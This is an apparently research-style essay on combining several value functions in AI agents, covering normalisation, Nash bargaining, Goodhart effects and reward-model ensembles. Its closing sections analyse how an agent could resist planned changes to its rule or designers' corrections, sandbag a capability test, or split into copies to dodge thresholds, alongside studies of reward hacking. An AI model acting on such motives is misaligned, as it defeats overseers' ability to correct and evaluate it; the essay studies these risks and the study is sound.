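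Nash made this condition one of the axioms for the product rule, which is the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Kıbrıs gives a two-party proof that moves from a larger feasible set to a smaller one, the reverse of the proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. He chooses units that put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the Nash solution at (1, 1). Every feasible pair of scores then adds up to at most 2, so the feasible set fits inside a larger symmetric set with (1, 1) on its frontier. By efficiency and symmetry, the rule must select (1, 1) from the larger set. Because (1, 1) is also in the original set, the condition requires the rule to select it there too.

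Not everybody accepts the independence axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection that if a party's best attainable score rises, its aspirations may reasonably rise too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to such a change, which makes it violate independence. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* treats the two solutions as opposite extremes. Within its class of standard solutions, only Nash bargaining satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity.

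A rule is much harder to defend if it responds to an option that is worse than another for every value. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do. The applications propose cash transfers to poor communities (a1), leaflets promoting veganism (a2), eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans (a3), and migraine research that injects rats with an enormous number of random chemicals (a4). Nobody would choose a4, since a1 is better on both theories.

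Suppose Abdullah gives both theories equal credence. Range normalisation sets each theory's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1, and Abdullah then adds the two theories' scores for each option. The table also shows the Nash product, with each theory's worst available score as the disagreement point.

| Grant | All species | Humans only | Normalised sum without a4 | With a4 | Nash product without a4 | With a4 |
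|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | **1.86** | 0 | **600** |
| a2 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 15 | 9 | **1.40** | 1.83 | **45** | 585 |
| a4 | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 | – | 0 |

Both methods choose a3 until the application for a4 arrives, then switch to a1. Without a4, the all-species theory's scores range from 10 to 20, so its 5-point preference for a3 over a1 counts as half of its range. With a4, the scores range from −50 to 20, and the same preference counts as 7 percent. The humans-only theory prefers a1 by a tenth of its range in both cases. Under Nash bargaining, a4 lowers the disagreement point from (10, 0) to (−50, 0). The all-species theory then gains a great deal from any of the other grants, which weakens its bargaining position.

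Variance normalisation, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the options, has the same problem. Without a4, the standard deviations are 4.1 for the all-species theory and 4.5 for the humans-only theory, and a3 wins. With a4, they are 28.4 and 4.8. The all-species theory's preference for a3 is then worth 5/28.4 = 0.18, and the humans-only theory's preference for a1 is worth 1/4.8 = 0.21, so a1 wins. Standardising rewards over a batch of answers, as in the experiments with the soft minimum, also makes the weights depend on which answers are in the batch.

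Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the range, the variance or the disagreement point only from options on the Pareto frontier. This removes a4 from the calculation, and all three methods choose a3 again. They conclude that Nash bargaining has no real advantage over normalised sums on this point.

The repair is fragile, though. Suppose the migraine research scores 10.01 on the humans-only theory, just above the cash transfers. It is now on the frontier, so its score of −50 counts and all three methods switch back to a1, even though Abdullah still does not intend to fund it. Raising an unwanted option's score by a hundredth of a point can therefore change which grant wins, and an agent that discovers many extreme options will often face this problem.

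A yardstick that doesn't depend on the available options avoids the problem. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the score for funding nothing, the Nash products of a1, a2 and a3 are 100, 0 and 135, and a3 wins whether or not a4 is available. Another approach is to measure the range over all possible options instead of only the available ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this also works for Abdullah, but the choice may still depend on dominated options in the wider set.

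### Two voting methods in gridworlds

An early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) showed how these problems affect agents that learn. The researchers trained agents in small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. The agents divided their credence between utilitarianism, which counts all harms, and a deontological theory, which counts only harms the agent causes. The researchers compared two ways of combining the theories.

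The first method, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Each theory is treated as a player with a budget of votes, and it learns to spend them for or against actions in whatever way best serves its own goals. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the largest total. Unlike Nash bargaining, the method does not multiply the theories' gains together.

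The second method was variance voting. For each theory, it subtracts the average action's expected future score from each action's, divides the difference by the theory's typical standard deviation, and weights the result by credence. Once learning stabilizes, this is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the options the agent encounters.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted the agent to take account of stakes, find compromises and ignore irrelevant options. Neither method did all three.

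| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people at risk makes intervention more likely | Not in a single decision; partly in a series | Yes |
| The agent can select a compromise | Not in the standard set-up | Yes |
| An unwanted option leaves the choice unchanged | Yes, in this test | No |

In the classic problem, the agent can divert the trolley so that it hits one person instead of X. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, even when X was large, because both theories used their whole voting budgets regardless of the stakes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the second value of X wasn't known in advance, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second problem, so the stakes had some effect. Variance voting responded to stakes even in a single decision. It averages the variance over many situations, so a theory casts a stronger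 vote when more people than usual are at risk.

The test of compromise offered three options: pushing a large man onto the tracks, which scored −1 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology; diverting the trolley towards two people, which scored −2 and −1; and doing nothing, which scored −X and 0. Nash voting chose only to push the man or do nothing, because the stronger theory gained nothing by compromising on diverting the trolley when it could outvote the other. Compromises did occasionally appear when the researchers trained each theory against opponents whose goals it wasn't given in advance. Variance voting diverted the trolley whenever the credences in the two theories were fairly similar.

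Nash bargaining would also compromise here. With X = 10, equal credences and the worst scores as the disagreement point, diverting the trolley gives gains of 8 and 3, for a product of 24. The other two options have products of 0, and no lottery has a higher product than 24.

The third test added a "doomsday" button to the classic trolley problem. Pressing it scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and was never the preferred option under either theory. Under variance voting, adding the button still changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases.

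A simplified version with one decision shows why. Let X = 5, with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism. Without the button, the two options are two standard deviations apart for each theory, so diverting the trolley gets 1.2 votes from utilitarianism and doing nothing gets 0.8 from deontology. With the button, utilitarianism's standard deviation rises from 2 to 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. The votes become 0.017 and 0.089, so the agent does nothing.

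Nash voting made the same choices with and without the button. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it satisfies independence in general but may select options that are worse for every theory, although they have no proof. Nash voting was also often hard to train, and the theories' strategies sometimes failed to settle. They prove that variance voting, once it has converged, never selects an option that is worse for every theory. Arrow's theorem helps explain the trade-off. Any voting rule without randomness that avoids such options and ignores irrelevant ones must let a single theory decide everything. But the theorem concerns rules without a common scale, so it doesn't rule out a sum or a minimum in fixed units. The agent could also have removed the doomsday option before the vote because both theories ranked it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this to less clear-cut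 cases.

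## Wrong and missing values under stronger optimisation

The doomsday button changed the agent's choice even though both theories scored the button correctly. New options can do more damage when some of the scores are wrong. An agent that searches harder finds more good options, but also more options whose scores are too high. It may also raise its scores by sacrificing something that no value function measures.

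### Choosing the best score also selects for error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Goodhart's law with exams. Marks usually reflect what students know, but if the incentives are strong enough, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

Part of the effect arises without any cheating. Suppose N options all have a true value of 0, and their scores contain independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring option is the one with the largest error, which averages about 1.5 when N is 10 and 3.2 when N is 1,000. As N grows, the agent expects a better result, but the true value stays at 0.

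This makes the agent too optimistic, but it doesn't make the search harmful. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. With a million options, each part rises to about 3.4, so the agent still gains from searching more.

Search does harm when worse options have larger errors in their scores. Suppose familiar plans are worth 1 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while novel plans are worth 0 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that compares one plan of each kind and picks the higher score chooses the novel one 16 percent of the time. With ten of each, it chooses a novel plan about 73 percent of the time, and with 1,000 of each, almost always. The agent could discount the high scores of novel plans, but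 only if it knew how unreliable those scores were.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured selection for error in reward models, which score a language model's answers. One reward model chose the best of several summaries, and others, trained on the same preference data from different starting points, scored its choice. With two summaries to choose from, the first model scored its choice 0.15 points higher than the others did. With 64, the gap was 0.53 points. All the models still rated the best of 64 above the best of two.

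Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, looking for cases where the true reward eventually falls. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then dropped as the agents optimised harder. They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Inside the shape, moving in the imperfect reward's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the direction that most increases the imperfect reward there may lower the true one. The agent crosses more faces as it optimises harder.

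In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers whether an agent should hold back if it knows only that its measure is imperfect. If the true goal is as likely to differ from the measure in one direction as in the other, the differences cancel, and the agent should maximise the measure anyway. But people usually know more than that. Suppose a factory should make nails but measures its output in straight pieces of metal. For the differences to cancel, it would have to be just as likely that people want as much metal and as few nails as possible, which is absurd. Designers could therefore tell the agent that maximising the measure would be worse than some default policy, which rules out many possible goals. A commenter doubted that this would help much, because the agent could switch to a different extreme policy that the warning didn't cover.

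### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging several scores of the same option reduces the error, provided the scores have different errors. If J scores have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0, nine scores cut the standard deviation to a third. With ρ = 0.5, they cut it only to 0.75, and adding more scores can't bring it below 0.71. The table shows the average error of the top-scoring option when all the options are equally good and σ = 1.

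| Scores averaged | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Nine, independent errors | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Nine, correlation 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss as an effective number of scores. J scores with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine scores with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8. The panel of four reward models they tested was equivalent to only about 1.5.

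Shared errors also can't be detected from the scores alone. Suppose every model in a panel rates answers with bullet points two points too high. The panel gives exactly the same scores as it would if bullet points really made answers two points better, so low disagreement doesn't show that the scores are right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. A larger ensemble removes independent errors but moves the language model towards whatever bias the ensemble's members share.

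Designers therefore need an outside check on quality. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the check look the same as an error that all the models share. Two checks with independent errors can solve this, but such checks are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Heavy tails

With normally distributed errors, the largest error among a million options averages 4.9. It can be much larger if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, if that probability is 1/t² for t above 1, the largest of 1,000 errors averages 56, and the largest of a million averages about 1,770. If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring option of a million is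 then almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the score as true value plus error, assume that the two are independent, and keep only options whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises:

- if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to where it was without any selection;
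- if the error has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

When the true value and the error are both normally distributed with the same spread, a score of 100 most likely comes from about 50 of each, because one value of 100 would be far rarer than two of 50. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is a single error of about 100, so a high score is almost no evidence about the true value.

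Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely the trained model is to produce an output as the original, averaged over the trained model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as desired.

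To see how, suppose the original model produces an output with an error above t with probability q = 1/t³. The trained model produces such outputs with probability p = 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error is then at least about 10. The divergence is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The divergence is 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the model exploits larger errors less often, so its average reward stays high while the divergence nearly disappears. If q were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay at about 10.

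The same limit severely restricts useful changes. If true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of D can raise its average by at most √(2D), which is 0.55 when D is 0.15 and 0.02 when D is 0.0003. A tight limit can therefore prevent the model from doing much good while still letting it exploit the error.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but the best one they found offered little to exploit, since producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35.

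Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In another example from the paper, options with true values between −1 and 1 have large random errors, and all other options have none. An extremely high score then almost certainly belongs to an option in that range, no matter how many better options exist. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value explains why over-optimisation occurs in practice even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

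A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward. This works badly if the true value is heavy-tailed too. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### What one bad score does under each rule

Suppose a plan's ten scores should all be 5, but one is 1,000 points too high or too low. The Nash entry is the geometric mean of the gains over a disagreement score of 0, which ranks plans in the same order as the product of those gains.

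| Method | No error | One score too high | One score too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 105 | −95 |
| Nash bargaining | 5 | 8.5 | excluded |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 5 | 5.1 | −993 |
| Minimum | 5 | 5 | −995 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One heavy-tailed score can dominate an average or a sum. If nine scores have normal errors and the tenth has an error of 1,770, averaging reduces that error only to 177, which still outweighs everything else. Such an error does not affect the minimum and barely affects the soft minimum.

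The minimum is sensitive to a score that is too low, but this often does little harm, because an agent with many equally good plans can choose another. A score that is too high does more damage because it makes the agent more likely to choose that plan. Suppose each of ten scores has an independent 1 percent chance of being far too high. At least one is too high in 9.6 percent of plans, but all ten are too high in one plan in 10²⁰. But if a single cause inflates all ten scores together in 1 percent of plans, the minimum offers no protection.

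Errors that make scores too low are a bigger problem on long lists, where they can make maximin reject nearly every good plan. Taking the minimum can also give extra influence to a judge whose verdicts are random, as the experiments with reversed verdicts showed.

If all ten scores estimate how well a plan serves A, taking the lowest protects A even when nine are inflated. If each score stands for a different value, taking the lowest stops an inflated score on one value from outweighing a low score on another, but it doesn't protect the value whose score is inflated. Suppose a plan really scores −50 on A and 5 on B, but the agent records A's score as 1,000. The lowest recorded score is 5, so maximin ranks this plan above one that really scores 4 on both.

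A designer could therefore collect several estimates for each value and combine them cautiously before applying a rule across the values. A median is useful for combining estimates because a few extreme errors don't affect it, but it would be a poor rule across values because it could ignore severe harm to a minority of them.

### Values that are not on the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when some values have no score, unlike in the previous examples. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. For a system that recommends online content, the reward might include advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being, which are harder to measure.

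The model assumes that:

- the person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises;
- raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the robot's reward rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot keeps improving it as far as it can.

If the robot's changes eventually settle, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could still increase its reward by lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so its changes wouldn't have settled.

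The person may still benefit at first. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* supposes that utility is x + 2y, that x + y cannot exceed 20, and that an agent starts at x = 2 and y = 10 and maximises x alone. Utility rises from 22 to 30 as the agent uses the spare resources. After that, each further point of x takes away a point of y, and utility falls to 20, below its starting value. If the agent had maximised y alone, utility would have reached 40, the highest possible. Omitting x would have done no harm because a point of y adds twice as much utility as a point of x and uses the same resources.

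Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which leaving any attribute out of the objective eventually does harm. Loosely, the condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Utility then eventually falls below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns can produce this result.

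For example, suppose utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), and a + b can't exceed 0. A robot whose reward is a starts at a = −2 and b = 2, where utility is −7.5. As it maximises its reward, utility improves to −2 when a and b both reach 0. If the robot continues to a = 5 and b = −5, utility falls to −148, although the robot's reward has risen throughout.

None of the aggregation rules can protect a value that is missing from the list, because they only take the scores of listed values as inputs. Suppose A, B and C each gain one point per unit spent on them, and the agent has 900 units. With all three on the list, Nash bargaining, maximin and the soft minimum give each of them 300. If the designer forgets C, these rules give A and B 450 each and C nothing. An equal-weight sum scores every division of the budget between A and B the same, but it also gives C nothing. Making the rule more cautious doesn't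 help C. Maximin can guarantee that listed values don't fall below the status quo, but that guarantee doesn't cover C.

### Limiting side effects and updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave all unmentioned attributes unchanged. If its reward correctly reflects the person's utility while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

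The other remedy is to update the reward regularly. At each update, the person includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small changes then help overall, because the robot takes resources only from attributes where those resources add less utility. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for the person to respond, and doesn't prevent the updates. A robot that could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in reward might do so before the next update, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

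Each remedy can improve on the starting point, but neither is sure to reach the best outcome. Combining them can reach it if resources have constant or diminishing returns. At every step, the person lists only the attributes with the highest and lowest returns, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose three attributes are worth √x, √y and √z, share 12 units and start at (10, 1, 1). Listing the first two leads to (5.5, 5.5, 1), and then listing the first and third leads to (3.25, 5.5, 3.25). Utility rises from 5.16 to 5.69, then to 5.95. Further steps approach the best split, (4, 4, 4), where utility is 6. The person never has to list all three attributes at once but does need to know the returns on each. This method therefore doesn't help with a value that nobody has thought of.

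### Whether value learning can keep up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes conflict. In reality, many things people care about rise and fall together, at least among outcomes that are easy to reach, and one action usually affects many values. Suppose the best available action adds one point to value A and one to value B. An agent that cares only about A will take it, and B will benefit. If the agent later discovers an action that adds 1.2 points to A but takes one from B, it will switch.

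Some alignment researchers have defended a more hopeful view. At any level of capability, a reward can be somewhat wrong and still produce good results, because the agent can't yet promote the values the reward measures without also promoting those it misses. The amount of error that can be tolerated shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people want, so the actual error may shrink too. The outcome depends on which shrinks faster, the actual error or the tolerable error. Limiting side effects would help by increasing the tolerable error.

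Better value learning will probably remove many simple mistakes, such as failing to notice that people care about diversity in their recommendations. It may not remove errors that appear only in unfamiliar situations, where people have given little feedback and which a stronger search is more likely to reach. The problem can also get worse even if the errors don't grow, because a stronger search finds more of the existing ones. The argument shows that failure isn't inevitable, but it gives little reason to expect value learning to stay ahead of the stronger search.

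### Experiments with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label pairs of answers, then trained five smaller models on these labels. They combined the five models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, and used the combined score to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. In this test, the variance penalty worked best with a multiplier of 0.5, which roughly corresponds to a soft minimum with k = 1.

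With accurate labels, all three methods improved the final result by up to about 30 percent compared with a single reward model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent. With these reversed labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation, so choosing from more answers eventually lowered the true score. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance avoided this.

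In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation on their own but eliminated it only with a small penalty on divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also favours using the lowest score, partly because doing so is simple.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They compared how well ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models chose the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

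| Method | Smallest reward models | Largest reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Average | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 72.7% | 88.3% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but the choice of method mattered much less. Caution helped slightly with the smallest models and hurt slightly with the largest. Diversity also helped. The average won 87.3 percent of the time, instead of 90.0, when the five largest models differed only in their training after pretraining.

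The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Taking the lowest score wouldn't have prevented these changes, because every reward model gave them higher scores.

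More recent work gives little reason to prefer one rule over another. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time, while using the lowest score and penalising disagreement each did so 10.8 percent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single reward model did so 7.5 percent of the time. The test had only 120 problems, and the model that wrote the answers was weak. These rules are also expensive because they need several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that organisations typically train only one for each area, and proposes a way to be cautious with just that one.

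Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested an equally weighted sum of two values, safety and progress on a task. A simulated robot considered up to 75 short movements at a time, predicted their effects with a separate simulator, and carried out the one with the highest sum. The researchers then added errors to the predictions, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the robot's arm respond too strongly.

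Across 60 tasks, considering 75 movements instead of one raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 49.8 percent when predictions were accurate, but only to 47.0 percent when they were flawed. More search still helped on average, but the errors removed about half of the gain. In one group of tasks, which the researchers highlighted because the effect was strong, going from 30 movements to 75 lowered safe completion from 82 to 70 percent and raised safety violations from 10 to 18 percent.

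A weighted sum can choose an unsafe movement because the predicted progress outweighs the predicted harm, or because the simulation doesn't predict the harm. Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the movement with the most progress from those with no predicted violation. This rules out trading safety for progress, but it can't correct a false prediction. With misplaced objects, the rule's unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 as the number of movements considered rose from five to 75.

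When the robot chose less strictly by score, picking movements at random but favouring higher-scoring ones, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent in the tests where the simulated arm responded too weakly. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress greatly improved results in the highlighted group but worsened them across the tests with the weak arm.

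## Should caution rise with capability?

A weak agent can do little damage, so designers might accept a rule that favours high totals at first and becomes more cautious later. A commenter on Taylor's reduced-impact proposal suggested such a rule, which is nearly linear when the AI has few resources and approaches maximin as they go to infinity. The soft minimum, which another commenter raised, fits because larger scores have the same effect as a larger k.

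### Three designs

Designers could get rising caution from a fixed function of the final scores, such as the soft minimum with a constant k. They could instead measure the agent's capability and increase a parameter as that capability grows. Or they could use one rule below a threshold and another above it.

The table shows each design applied to the linear budget, where A scores 2x and B scores R − x. The dial is a power mean of order p = 1 − R/10. It is close to the sum for a tiny budget, equals Nash bargaining at R = 10, and approaches maximin as R grows further. The switch changes from the sum to maximin at R = 10. Each pair lists A's score, then B's.

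| R | Soft minimum, k = 0.1 | Dial | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (8.0, 1.0) | (6.7, 1.7) | (10, 0) |
| 9 | (10.6, 3.7) | (9.3, 4.3) | (18, 0) |
| 11 | (12.0, 5.0) | (10.7, 5.7) | (7.3, 7.3) |
| 100 | (71.3, 64.4) | (69.8, 65.1) | (66.7, 66.7) |

With the switch, A's score falls from 18 to 7.3 when the budget grows from 9 to 11. The dial avoids such a loss here, but not when A is much easier to serve. If each unit adds 2,000 points to A instead of 2, the dial gives A 7.0 units at R = 8 and 0.4 at R = 20, so A's score drops from about 13,900 to 875. With the soft minimum, neither value's score falls as this budget grows. The soft minimum maximises a fixed total with diminishing returns, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's result on resource monotonicity covers that case.

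A fixed function also doesn't have to approach maximin as resources grow. Suppose the agent maximises the total of −1/(1 + v/10)² over the scores v. The coefficient of inequality aversion is then 3v/(v + 10), which is near 0 for tiny scores, 1.5 at a score of 10, and always below 3. In the linear budget, A gets everything until R is about 1.3, and its share then falls towards 39 percent, compared with 33 percent under maximin. Inequality aversion rises with the scores, but only to a level close to the one people chose in the surveys cited by Fleurbaey and Zambrano.

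### Reasons to become more cautious

The simplest reason for caution to rise with capability is that the stakes grow. If an agent with 10 units of resources neglects value B, somebody can make up for it out of next year's budget, but if the agent controls most resources, nobody else has enough left to repair the damage. A stronger search also finds more options with inflated scores, which distort a sum more easily than any other rule for combining values.

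Another reason for caution to rise with capability is that an agent with more resources may have less need for the last unit of any one value. Suppose x units of resources give value A a score of 100x/(x + 1), and y units give value B a score of 100y/(y + 10). Both scores approach 100 as resources grow. With 10 units to divide, the total score under maximin is 19 percent below the highest possible total. With 1,000 units, it is only 0.2 percent below. Caution then sacrifices almost nothing, but it also achieves very little, raising the lower score from 98.7 to 98.9.

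Some people also fear any single set of values controlling everything, even their own, because they might be wrong or change their minds. A rule that spreads resources more evenly as the agent becomes more capable would reduce that risk for the values on its list.

### What caution costs

When returns don't diminish, a cautious rule can sacrifice nearly all of the total score. Suppose a budget R is split into x for A and y for B, and A scores ax while B scores y, with a > 1. Maximising the sum gives A the whole budget, for a total of aR. Maximin equalises the two scores at aR/(1 + a), so it keeps a fraction 2/(1 + a) of that total. Nash bargaining splits the budget evenly and keeps (1 + a)/(2a). The table shows the share of the total that each rule sacrifices, which is the same for every R.

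| Rule | A twice as easy to serve | A 2,000 times as easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 25% | just under 50% |
| Power mean with a coefficient of 3 | 31% | 99.3% |
| Maximin | 33% | 99.9% |

If the feasible set is convex, Nash bargaining guarantees each of n values at least 1/n of its highest possible gain. No option's total can exceed the sum of those highest gains, so Nash bargaining achieves at least 1/n of the largest possible total. The loss is therefore at most half with two values, but could reach 90 percent with ten. The power mean in the middle row uses roughly the inequality aversion found in the surveys, and even it loses almost as much as maximin when one value is much easier to serve than the others.

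In the satiable budget, the share of the total that maximin gives up also rises with R, from 28 percent at R = 10 to 99.97 percent at R = 1,000,000. Nash bargaining gives up 8 percent at R = 1,000,000. A rule that approaches maximin as the agent grows would therefore become strict just when strictness gives up the largest share of the total.

These trade-off rates are meaningful only if a point of A is worth as much as a point of B. Otherwise, A might be "2,000 times as easy" just because someone chose smaller units for it.

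Rising caution can also let a value included by mistake take most of the resources. Earlier, a value C that gained only 0.001 points per unit took nearly the whole budget under maximin. Under the soft minimum with k = 1, C gets nothing while the budget is small. The next unit is worth 2e^(−2x) if spent on A, e^(−y) if spent on B and 0.001 if spent on C, so C starts to receive resources only when the first two have fallen to 0.001, at R = 10.7. After that, C gets 99.85 percent of every further unit, because it takes 1,000 units to match each point that B gains. If C is on the list by mistake, designers who tested the agent with 10 units would see no sign of the problem. The commenter who proposed the rule wanted to stop one value from crowding out the rest, but a rule that ends at maximin only delays this.

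A more capable agent may also know more about what people value, which is a reason for it to become less cautious. If the value functions are rival hypotheses, good evidence should let the agent act on the most likely one. But under a soft minimum, weights hardly affect the agent's choices once scores are large, so the evidence has little influence. Better knowledge doesn't settle conflicts between people, so the case for rising caution is stronger for an agent that serves many people than for one that is unsure about a single goal.

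### An agent that expects its rule to change

An agent that expects the switch also has a reason to prevent it. Suppose an agent maximises the sum now and knows that it will change to maximin when its resources reach 10. In the linear budget, 10 units produce a total of 20 under the sum and 13.3 under maximin. The agent judges the future by its present rule, so it would give up as much as a third of its resources to prevent the switch, since the remaining 6.7 units would still produce about 13.3 under the sum. If A were 2,000 times as easy to serve, the agent would give up as much as 99.9 percent.

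The agent could also avoid the switch by keeping its resources low. Under maximin, R units produce a total of 4R/3, which exceeds 20 only when R is above 15, so the agent would turn down any growth that left it with between 10 and 15 units. In the case with 2,000, it would refuse to grow unless it could get beyond 10,005 units.

A dial weakens this motive but doesn't remove it. The dial in the table sets p to 0.5 at R = 5 and to −1 at R = 20. At R = 5, the agent would be willing to give up 6.4 percent of the later 20 units to keep its current rule.

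Relaxing the rule over time is worse. If designers start with maximin and plan to switch to the sum once they trust the agent, the agent would give up almost all its resources to stop the switch, because the sum will leave B with nothing.

A fixed function of final outcomes creates no such motive, because the agent will rank outcomes the same way when it is rich as it does now. It becomes more cautious as it gets richer, but only because its scores have moved to another part of the same curve. If the agent resets every score to zero each year and counts only new gains instead of final outcomes, its rule effectively changes each year and the conflict returns.

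The agent must also apply the function to each outcome before averaging over probabilities. Otherwise it may prefer a coin toss to either of its possible results, and so prefer to toss again after the coin has landed.

If designers give an agent a fixed function and later decide that the function was wrong, the agent still has as much reason to resist them as the first agent had to resist its switch.

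### Measuring capability

In these examples capability is a single number, R, that everybody can see. A real dial or switch needs a test of capability, and the agent may have a reason to do badly on it. Suppose an agent with 12 units can appear to have fewer than 10. It then keeps maximising the sum and gets a total of 24, instead of 16 under maximin.

The designers also have to decide what counts as one agent. A thousand copies with 9 units each all fall below the threshold, but together they control 9,000 units and give all of them to A.

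Even an honest test may not reveal how an agent behaves when more is at stake. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of its average payoff. They raised that average from $10 to $10 million. They counted a model as more risk-averse the more it was willing to give up for certainty.

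| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

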